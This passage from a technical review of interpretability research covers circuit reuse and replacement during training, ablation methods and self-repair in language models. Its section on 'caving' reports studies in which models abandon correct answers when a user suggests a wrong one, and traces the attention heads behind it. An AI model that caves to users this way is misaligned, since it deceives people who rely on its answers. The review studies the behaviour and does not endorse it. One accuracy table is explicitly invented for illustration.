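A model can build the right geometry and still fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the graph experiment with four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, and found the same reorganisation. The models could reliably continue the list when it was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, even though their representations of the words were about as good as before, and if anything slightly better.

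Lepori and colleagues then gave the models a task that requires using the layout. After the random walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two steps below", and had to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. For rules that move one step, choosing at random among neighbours already seen in the walk would give about 33%. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so an inability to learn the rule explains only part of the failure. The words' representations also lost some of their grid arrangement when the words appeared in the examples. Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions) did better when the words lay along a line, but still failed on grids.

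Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if a researcher can decode it but the network does not use it for the task. An inert representation would pass every test in this section that relies on activations alone, including the criterion of the old readout. To explain a sudden gain as restructuring, one therefore has to show both that the geometry changed and that the new geometry changes the network's answers. In the experiments with fixed weights, the rearrangement also relies on abilities that the network acquired during training, as it did in Miconi and Kay's network. A model could therefore begin to rearrange its representations in this way partway through training because it had gained one new head, in which case the change would be restructuring in the activations and completion in the weights.

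## Circuits that are kept, extended or replaced

A network can hold a representation that it does not use, so researchers need evidence about which parts of the network produce the answer as well as evidence about geometry. If they know which parts carried out the component tasks before a sudden gain, they can check whether the same parts are used in the target task afterwards. They should be under both completion and restructuring, so if an unrelated mechanism produces the new ability, neither explanation is right.

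### Finding a circuit at each checkpoint

The search for a circuit usually starts with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For example, "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, replace one component's activity with its activity on the other input, and measure how much the network's preference between "is" and "are" changes. Language models have too many components to test one by one, so most searches estimate each component's effect from gradients. Researchers then keep the components with the largest estimated effects and test them as a group.

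Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used two such tests on this kind of sentence. They measured the model's preference as a gap G, the average logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. Ablating the circuit shows how *necessary* it is, and replacing its activity with its activity on the other sentence shows how *sufficient* it is:

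necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G on the other sentence)

In the final version of Pythia-1B, the gap was 3.48. Ablating a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head lowered it to 0.76, so the circuit was 78% necessary. Changing the whole sentence would move the gap to −3.48. Swapping only the circuit's activity moved it to −2.29, so the circuit was 83% sufficient.

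Repeating the search at each checkpoint gives a series of circuits to compare. The usual score is the *Jaccard index*, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It falls when components are replaced, but also when a circuit only shrinks or grows. Dividing the number of shared components by the size of the smaller circuit avoids this, because the result is 1 whenever one circuit contains the other.

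Three things can happen to an earlier component or circuit. Under *reuse*, it takes part in the new ability. Under *replacement*, it stops mattering and a different mechanism does its job. Under *turnover*, the components change but the algorithm they carry out stays the same. A list of components can't distinguish replacement from turnover, because in both cases old components drop off the list and new ones appear.

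### A grammar circuit that narrows and changes heads

Yao and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten smaller models, each with 410 million parameters and different random starting weights. The ability appeared abruptly. Up to step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right because it favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 the smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and they ended at 91.7%.

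At each checkpoint the researchers ranked the neurons active at the subject and counted how many they needed for a circuit that was at least half necessary and half sufficient. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, with both overlap scores calculated from the reported counts.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Shared with previous checkpoint | Share of the smaller set | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
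| 2,000 | 555 | – | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 84% | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 94% | 0.67 |

The Jaccard index between the first two checkpoints is only 0.12, mainly because the sets differ so much in size. With 555 and 83 neurons, it could not have exceeded 0.15. The later sets are largely subsets of the earlier ones, which would almost never happen by chance, since the model has about 131,000 such neurons and even two random sets of 42 and 21 would rarely share one. The network therefore kept a core of neurons and came to depend on fewer of them. This resembles strengthening, but only the share contributed by each remaining neuron grew, while the ability as a whole stayed much the same.

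The attention heads in this circuit carry the subject's number to the position where the verb comes. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 did almost all of this. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. As it took over, neurons that had sent their signal through a layer 15 head began sending it through the new one. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end. The algorithm stayed the same, since neurons still detected a plural subject, a head still carried that information forward, and later neurons still favoured the matching verb. The circuit therefore reused its neurons but replaced its leading heads. Yao and colleagues report that Curt Tigges and colleagues found the same combination of a stable algorithm and changing components across four tasks in 2024.

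Two of the smaller models had sudden setbacks in training, and their circuits changed much more. In one, none of the 12 neurons in the circuit at step 50,000 were among the final 30, although accuracy on agreement did not fall. The other lost much of its ability at agreement and had to relearn it, and only one of its previous 35 neurons was among the final 255. Accuracy alone would have revealed only the second change.

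Nearly all of this happened after the sudden gain, which limits what it can explain about the gain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms by chance from existing features that help with agreement, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. If so, the gain itself would involve reusing features, but they leave testing this to future work.

### The same function in different heads

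Induction circuits, which copy whatever followed a word the last time it appeared, are a similar case. A *previous-token head* in an early layer adds information about the preceding word to each word. A later *induction head* uses this information to find the word to copy.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked these heads in three open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. Xu gave each model random sequences in which a pair AB occurred once and A then appeared again. A head counted as an induction head if it attended from the second A to B more than 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Xu then compared the heads that passed this test at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end of training. The Jaccard index of the two sets was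 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

Those scores correspond to different histories. Xu reports how many heads the final circuits had and which heads dropped out, which is enough to work out the rest.

| Model | Heads at formation | Kept | Dropped | Joined later | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
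| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

OLMo only extended its circuit, whereas Pythia and OLMoE replaced heads. The overlap score is coarse because there are so few heads. If Pythia had kept one of the heads it lost, its score would have been 0.5. Varying the threshold from 30× to 100× moved the score between 0.2 and 0.5, and there was only one training run per model.

A head can stop looking like an induction head and still matter for induction, so Xu also ablated the heads that had dropped out. In Pythia, ablating the three lost heads lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points at formation but had no measurable effect at the end of training. All three had turned into attention sinks, which are heads that attend to the first position regardless of the text. In OLMoE, ablating the lost heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. One of them had turned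 into a sink and no longer mattered. Another now attended to the earlier copy of the current word, which is part of finding what to copy, and ablating it alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Another OLMoE head, which never passed the test for induction heads, had done only this job throughout training. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about half a point for random heads.

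These final losses are small in absolute terms because the models got only about 4–5% of the sequences right by then, so a loss of three points is most of their remaining accuracy. Xu compared each with several random ablations, which makes the contrast between the two kinds of lost head fairly convincing. The head that moved to the earlier copy stayed in the circuit but changed function, which is a small-scale restructuring with no gain in ability.

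Induction appeared early in all three models and persisted while the heads performing it changed. Comparing a checkpoint from before a gain with the finished model would therefore mix the changes that caused the gain with later turnover among the heads. The two checkpoints need to come from shortly before and shortly after the gain.

### What a decline in "reuse" means

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report that circuit "reuse" declined during the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, another open model. By "reuse" they mean how often the same components recur across different examples of a task at a single checkpoint, so the decline does not show that components were lost from one checkpoint to the next.

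For each example i, they take the highest-scoring tenth of the model's attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, the blocks of neurons that process each word separately. Call this set Cᵢ. The task's circuit S contains every component that appears in at least a chosen share P of these sets. Then

reuse at P = the average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

OLMo-2-1B has 272 components, so each Cᵢ has about 27. If 12 of them typically belong to S, reuse is 44%. With P at 95%, reuse was between 44% and 67% across tasks in the first 32 billion tokens. It fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, then stayed between 0% and 26%, depending on the task, for the rest of the main training run.

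This number could fall because the model began to treat different examples differently, even if it still used every earlier component. The number therefore does not directly measure replacement. For most of the run, the model also performed near chance on addition, science questions and a task of copying colours from the prompt, so it had little working mechanism to keep or lose.

During a short final stage of training on curated data, accuracy on the colour task jumped from 38% to 98%, and reuse on that task rose to about 30%. These results don't show that the circuit caused the jump, because ablating it did no more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds.

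### One strategy replaces another with the same heads

The same components can also come to carry out a different algorithm. This is the opposite of turnover, in which different components come to carry out one algorithm. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced a case in detail in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each. Every training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image whose label the network had to give. The third image always came from the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training.

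The network could solve this task by finding the matching image in the sequence and copying its label, which is in-context learning, or by memorising every class's label in its weights. Both strategies give the right answer on the training sequences, so ordinary accuracy can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore built four tests in which the strategies behave differently.

| Change to the sequence | Strategy that still succeeds |
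|---|---|
| The two labels become 0 and 1 | Copying the label from the sequence |
| Neither the matching image nor its label appears | Memory alone |
| The right label appears, but beside the wrong image | Memory, or memory limited to the labels on offer |
| The two labels change places | Copying gives one answer and memory the other |

Early in training the network copied labels from its context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, copying coexisted with recall of remembered labels, and on the test with exchanged labels the network's answers gradually shifted from the copied label to the remembered one. By the end of training copying had disappeared. The network almost never succeeded by memory alone, but it reached 98.7% on the third test, where a right label was present beside the wrong image. It had learned a hybrid strategy that remembers which label belongs to each class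 but chooses only among the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, attends most to the positions where they match, and passes on the *value* from those positions. In the early network, first-layer heads attended to the previous position, so each label carried information about the image before it. Second-layer heads, acting as ordinary induction heads, found the label whose image matched the third image and copied it to the output. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own position instead, so each label carried information about itself. The second-layer heads then found and copied the label that training had linked to the third image.

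Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced their second-layer weights with those from the end of training. Every checkpoint after the first flat stretch behaved as it had with its own weights, even those at which the network was still copying. In the second, they froze the first layer at various points and let the second layer keep changing, and the network's behaviour stayed almost the same. The whole change of strategy therefore came from the first layer.

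Here a slower hybrid strategy replaced copying but reused its second layer with little change. The two strategies competed for the first layer and shared the second, and the researchers called this combination "coopetition", a term from game theory. They found that copying could emerge quickly only because the hybrid strategy was developing at the same time.

The final circuit also shows signs of this history. A single-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy, so the two-layer network didn't need its first layer for it. But removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's values cut accuracy on the third test from 98.7% to 59.3%, and removing its contribution to the keys cut it to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps the hybrid strategy uses the first layer because it developed around heads that already relied on that layer.

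Under the working definitions used here, the second layer kept its role because it still turned the same inputs into the same outputs. The first-layer heads changed roles and the network added no part, so the rise on the third test is a case of restructuring. The change was gradual and happened in a very small network on an artificial task, but it is important for methods. The algorithm changed while the heads mostly stayed the same, so a list of the heads in the circuit might look much the same before and after. In Xu's models, the list changed even though the algorithm did not. Overlap between lists, whether high or low, therefore cannot show whether a circuit was reused or replaced.

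### Post-training mostly works on what is there

Developers pretrain a language model on large amounts of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The first stage of this further training usually uses example conversations, and later stages use preferred answers and reinforcement learning. Because a new behaviour can appear after little further training, researchers have looked for what the pretrained model already contained.

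A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to a wrong option when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this caving in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They tested four kinds of misleading cue, including a false earlier answer attributed to the model. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found eight heads that together accounted for most of the effect. Resetting those heads' outputs to their values without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%.

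A behaviour can seem to appear suddenly because the earlier network could not handle the test. Base models, which have had only pretraining, cave (abandon a correct answer in response to a cue) less than assistants do in the chat format that assistants use. This fits the usual view that assistant training teaches models to cave. But four of the six base models barely answer questions correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text they answer well and cave often, and the increase in caving disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had seemed to acquire it.

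Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the assistant model. Caving barely changed, so the difference between the two models did not lie in those weights. They also trained the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. This raised caving in chat format to at least the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads they had found in the finished assistant accounted for 54% to 73% of the changed answers.

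Even this training was not necessary for caving. Placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the untrained base model's caving from 22% to 69%, on questions where an assistant model caves. Adding a single direction to its activations at an early layer raised caving to 87%, compared with 78% in the model trained on the full set, although the base model then answered fewer questions correctly without a cue. So the later layers could already follow cues in this format once something activated them. If training supplied only that signal, the change was close to completion, because the base model lacked only a way to switch the circuit on. But training may have produced caving through a different signal.

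The last stage of training seems to strengthen an existing circuit. The cue's effect on the answer was larger after reinforcement learning than before it in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two pairs of models, running each model with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. These layers already influenced the cue's effect in the base models. In the Llama base model, increasing attention to the cue in those layers from zero to four times its normal strength raised the cue's effect on answers from 0.05 to 0.23.

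Gupta and colleagues report limits to this account. The circuit plays only a modest part when the model writes free-form answers, and the results did not meet thirteen of the criteria set in advance. In one model pair, the first control swaps moved the effect about as much as the middle layers did, apparently because some included a layer with an important head. New controls that avoided this layer had little effect. Copying some weights of a few heads also can't show that training left everything else unchanged.

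Other studies also suggest reuse. As the review by Gupta and colleagues reports, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found that further training strengthened an existing circuit for keeping track of entities in a text, and Samyak Jain and colleagues found that it can add a thin wrapper around existing abilities. Andrew Lee and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and found that the model kept its pretrained ability to produce toxic text but learned to bypass it. This last result is harder to describe as reuse. The old mechanism no longer determines the output, so something has replaced it at the level of behaviour.

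There are also signs of additions, such as the chat-specific features that remained in Minder and colleagues' improved crosscoder. The post-training recipe also matters. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu-3 assistant started from the same base model, but cues affected Meta's model considerably less. Different recipes may start with mostly existing mechanisms but train models to use them differently.

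### Several circuits for one behaviour

All these comparisons assume that a network has only one circuit for a task. Maxime Méloux and colleagues challenged this in 2025 using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. For simple logical functions, they found several circuits in the same network that reproduced the same behaviour. If a search can return any of them, searches at successive checkpoints might return different circuits even if the network had not changed.

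Li and Subramani compared circuits in five language models of two to four billion parameters. For the same model and task, two gradient-based search methods found circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.23 when the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were single neurons. When Li and Subramani used one method on two different tasks, the circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by 0.56 on average. In this comparison, changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did.

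Xu's early and late circuits overlapped by about a third, which is no lower than the overlap Li and Subramani found between two methods applied to a single unchanged network. The comparison is rough, since Xu's circuits had one to five heads and Li and Subramani's had dozens of parts. Xu also used the same test throughout, so the differences between checkpoints don't come from a change of method. Still, a low overlap is weak evidence that a circuit was replaced unless we have some idea of how low it would be if the circuit hadn't changed.

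One can reply that different lists may describe the same mechanism, because if several heads do the same job, two methods may each find only some of them. Whether a circuit has been replaced depends on whether its steps have changed. In Yao and colleagues' models, the same three steps remained while the heads that carried out one of them changed. Their checks also suggest that different methods agree more on the core of a circuit than on the rest of it. Two ways of scoring neurons in Pythia-1B agreed on 42 of the top 50 but only 356 of the top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were near the top of both lists, and both methods showed the early circuit spread over many neurons and the late one concentrated in a few.

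This reply moves the question from the components to the algorithm, which may be no easier to identify. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could match the same network. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by designing inputs on which the candidate strategies gave opposite answers. Such inputs can rule out a particular rival and distinguish replacement from turnover, but they cannot prove that only one algorithm fits.

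A claim that a network replaced a mechanism should therefore meet three conditions. First, the circuit should differ more between checkpoints than it does when the search is repeated on a single checkpoint with new examples and, if possible, a second method. Second, ablating the old components should hurt the ability before the change and, after it, do no more harm than ablating random components of the same kinds. Pythia's three lost induction heads met this condition, although a component can also seem unimportant because of self-repair, when others make up for its loss. Third, the network should treat some inputs differently in a way that only a new algorithm would predict. Otherwise, the change may be turnover.

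Claims of reuse need a baseline too, because some components take part in almost every task. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit of heads and blocks damaged a task about as much as ablating its own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under one search method and 5.4 under the other. For circuits of neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. A head that helped with a component task and also helps with the target task after a sudden gain is evidence of completion only if it matters more to the target task than to unrelated tasks, because the network will need its general-purpose components for the new ability however it acquired that ability.

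## What removing components reveals

Ablation directly tests which parts of a circuit an ability needs, which a list of the parts doesn't show. It is well suited to distinguishing a network that gained a missing component from one that reorganised its representations, because the two explanations make different predictions about which abilities will fail together. But the result also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed part and how the rest of the network responds.

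### What takes the place of a missing part

Removing a component from a transformer means replacing its output with another value, because later layers still take that output as input. Researchers use three main replacements. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to the component's average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* copies the component's output from a different input.

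Suppose an attention head writes the value 3 in some direction when the subject of a sentence is singular, and 5 when it is plural. Mean ablation always writes 4, which removes the information about grammatical number but stays within the head's normal range. Zero ablation also removes that information, but the head never normally writes 0, so later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. Resampling writes 3 or 5, so about half the time it changes nothing, and otherwise it writes the wrong value.

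The choice of replacement values can matter a great deal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else in the model. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. The higher rate with zeros is misleading because networks contain components that push against the right answer. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these as well, so the right answer's score can end up higher than in the intact model.

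Small effects are especially sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits worked slightly better on the group of inputs used to find them. This advantage was significant in every model with resampling and in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. Large effects are less sensitive, and Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about circuits with zeros as with means. Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits pass it much more easily than even part of *causal scrubbing*, which resamples activity from inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent.

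### What each explanation predicts

The accuracies below are invented to illustrate what to expect from removing components of the imaginary model that names the capital of a person's country of birth. The "newest part" is the component whose effect on the target task grew most during the jump.

| State of the network | Country of birth | Capital of a country | Capital of the birth country |
|---|---|---|---|
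| Before the jump, intact | 92% | 96% | 4% |
| Before the jump, birth lookup removed | 6% | 96% | 4% |
| After the jump, intact | 92% | 96% | 84% |
| Completion, newest part removed | 92% | 96% | 4% |
| Completion, birth lookup removed | 6% | 96% | 4% |
| Completion, capital lookup removed | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| Restructuring, newest part removed | 15% | 60% | 4% |
| Restructuring, birth lookup removed | 90% | 96% | 80% |
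| Restructuring, capital lookup removed | 92% | 5% | 4% |

Under completion, removing the newest part returns the network to its state before the jump, so it fails the target task and performs the component tasks only as well as it did then. Accuracy on the component tasks therefore has to be compared with its level before the jump. If the new head had also raised accuracy on birth countries from 92% to 97%, a fall back to 92% would still fit completion.

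If the network has reorganised its representations, removing the newest part also damages the component tasks, because they now depend on it. Alternatively, the component tasks may depend on different parts than before. In the table, the old birth lookup was essential before the jump but hardly matters after it.

Two other cases complicate this. If the connecting head already existed and only grew stronger, removing it after the jump gives the same result as completion. The results differ only at the earlier checkpoint, where removing the head would already lower the right answer's score, even though the model answers wrongly with or without it. If the network instead restructured by aligning two sets of directions, without adding a new part, it may have no component whose removal affects only the target task. Removing either lookup would give the same result as under completion. Failing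 to find a connecting head is weak evidence of restructuring, since the search may have missed it.

A finished language model has shown something close to the completion pattern. In off-by-one addition, the prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model has to infer that it should add one to every sum. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified attention heads responsible for this extra step. Removing them lowered accuracy on off-by-one addition to 0% and raised it on ordinary addition to 100%. This happened whether the heads were replaced with zeros, with averages taken from ordinary sums, or with a replacement chosen for each prompt. The extra step therefore builds on ordinary addition, which works without it. But the experiment used only one finished model, so it can't show that these heads developed last.

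### Removing two parts at once

Researchers often remove two components separately and then together, to find out whether one depends on the other. If f is the network's performance, the *interaction* between parts A and B is

I(A, B) = f(both intact) − f(A removed) − f(B removed) + f(both removed)

This equals the two separate losses added together, minus the loss from removing both. It is zero if the parts contribute independently.

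In the completed network, take A as the newest head and B as the birth lookup. Removing either or both leaves accuracy on the target task at 4%, so I = 84 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 80 points. The two old lookups also have an interaction of 80, although neither is new. So do the newest part and the capital lookup in the restructured network. In general, if performance is F with both parts and falls to a floor c without either of them, then

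I = F − c − c + c = F − c

which is the whole of the ability above the floor. A large positive interaction shows that the ability needs both parts at once, and it would do so under completion and restructuring alike. The interaction can't separate them by itself.

Its sign carries some information. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses three toy gates. In the version below, each of two parts outputs 1 when intact and 0 when removed, x is the sum of their outputs, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

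| Gate | Output | Both intact | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Adder | ReLU(x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In an OR gate, two parts can substitute for each other, so removing either one alone has no effect. Two of the automatic search methods tested on this gate found only one of the parts, and a third found neither.

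*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes removing features, three at a time, from a model trained on single-cell data. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases, and larger in only 0.14%. The paper interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features together. But the result fits jointly necessary features at least as well as redundant ones, because removing either input of an AND gate lowers its output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by only 1.

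The scale of measurement can also create an interaction. Suppose the right answer's score leads by 0.5, and two parts each add 0.3 to that lead. Removing either part leaves a lead of 0.2, and removing both leaves −0.1. Measured by the lead, the interaction is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, so the parts are independent. But accuracy stays at 100% when either part is removed and falls to 0% when both are, which gives an interaction of −100 points, as if each part were a backup for the other.

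The interaction between two parts may also depend on a third. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, analysed a rule whose output is 1 when an odd number of three random binary inputs are 1. A model that knows the rule is always right when it has all three inputs, and right half the time when random values replace any of them. With the third input intact, the interaction between the other two is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. With the third replaced, it is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Standard methods that give each pair a single number returned either 0 or ±0.25.

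Aghilar and colleagues instead suggest calculating three numbers for each input. The unique part is the smallest gain the input brings in any context. The redundant part is the gain it brings alone minus that smallest gain, and the synergistic part is its largest gain minus the gain it brings alone. For the rule above, these are 0, 0 and 0.5, which correctly reflects that each input is useful only in combination with others.

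### Self-repair

The best-studied example of misleading ablation comes from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads for this task. *Name movers* copy "Mary" to the output, *negative name movers* lower its score, and *backup name movers* became noticeable only after the team removed the name movers. Researchers usually measure performance by the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

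*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. This compensation is called self-repair. If a connecting head formed during a jump and other heads could make up for its loss, removing it might barely affect the target task, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it was not the missing component.

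The amount of repair varies between networks. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on similar sentences in six Pythia models by comparing the removed heads' direct contribution to the margin, D, with the harm that reached the output, H:

H = D − R − B − N

R is the reduction in suppression from heads that normally suppress the predicted name, which have less to suppress after the removal. B is the change in the contributions of all other components, and N is the effect of rescaling activations just before the output. When the removed contribution was 0.5 logits, the margin rose by about 0.05 in the 410-million-parameter model and fell by about 0.38 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The suppression behind R also strengthened and weakened during the training of some models, so the same removal could do less damage at one checkpoint than at another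 even though the removed part contributed just as much at both.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small with those from a prompt containing different names. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, but replacing only the circuit's 26 lowered it by about 4.8. The other heads helped while the circuit was intact, and replacing them lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit's heads had been replaced, the others pushed towards the wrong name, and replacing them too raised the margin by 1.08.

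They also showed that two common ways of measuring a head's importance can disagree widely. Restoring one name mover's normal activity in a run on the altered prompt raised the margin by 2.58, but removing that activity from a normal run lowered it by only 0.29. The difference, −2.28, is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it, calculated with the same four-term formula. The negative sign means that the rest of the network largely compensates when the head is removed. Other heads matter only when the rest of the circuit is working. Heads that detect a repeated name, for example, had almost no effect when restored alone, because the altered prompts contained no repeated name to pass on.

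The effect of removing several groups of components can depend on more than the interactions between pairs of groups. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) treats name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers as three groups. The effect of removing the name movers and negative name movers together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 1.83 logits with mean ablation. A prediction for removing all three groups that included every pairwise interaction was still off by 0.32 logits with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation.

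### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly an effect of the measurement. They pair each input with a partner from the opposite class, such as a true statement and a false one that differs in a single detail. Let m be the midpoint between a component's values on the two inputs, and Δ its value on the partner minus its value on the original input. Setting the component to any value v then amounts to a dose

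λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the component keeps its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the class, and at −1 it takes the partner's value.

For a singular sentence, the head that writes 3 for singular subjects and 5 for plural ones has m = 4 and Δ = 2. Mean ablation writes 4, a dose of 0, and resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1. Zero ablation gives 2(4 − 0)/2 = 4, which makes the singular signal four times as strong instead of removing it. For a plural sentence, Δ = −2 and the dose is −4, so zero ablation reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. Mean ablation also goes wrong when the component's output differs little between the two inputs. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, its dose was as large as 5.1 in some pairs.

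They tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these core neurons to various doses and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

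contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the part contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of them it was negative, so they opposed the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call these *counterweights*. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

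If a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is removed. An ordinary ablation would record a gain of 3 and suggest that the part had begun to compensate, though its response to the core never changed. The same applies to a part that seems dormant. With own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 after the removal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a backup head in GPT-2 small whose effect grew similarly, from 0.05 to 0.31, after the name movers were removed. Deleting the signal can't show whether such a head switched on or had always been offsetting it, but reducing the signal by intermediate amounts can.

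On this view, if other parts become more important after an ablation, that is no evidence that the network restructured itself. The evidence covers one true-or-false task, at a single position in the prompt, and the researchers chose the parts because they promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers acknowledge that some components elsewhere may stay inactive until another part fails.

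### Finding the backups

Whatever causes self-repair, a researcher needs to know which parts are responsible for it. Gong and colleagues start from a set of primary parts S that someone has already identified. For every other part u, they measure the effect of removing it while S is intact and again after removing S, and rank the parts by how much the effect grew:

growth of u = effect of removing u with S gone − effect of removing u with S intact

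This is the interaction between u and S, apart from sign and scale. Gong and colleagues measure each effect by the size of the change in the model's output scores, giving more weight to words with higher predicted probability. Testing the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes only 284 passes through the test prompts.

Each ranking was scored by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Zeroing heads one at a time scored 0.60, the best method that uses only the intact model scored 0.67, and ranking by growth scored 0.94. Ranking by growth did less well on average precision, which penalises other heads ranked near the top. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the best method on the intact model.

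Two controls make the result more convincing. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the AUC fell to 0.40, so the method was not merely finding heads that react to any disturbance. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, which prevented those eight from compensating. This removed a further 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The evidence for other mechanisms is much weaker. The ranking agreed in direction with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

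To study a sudden gain, one could remove the newest component and look for heads whose effect on the target task then grows. If there are any, the same test is worth running on a checkpoint from before the jump. If a backup head could already do the newest component's job at that point, that component wasn't what the network lacked.

### Removing parts throughout training

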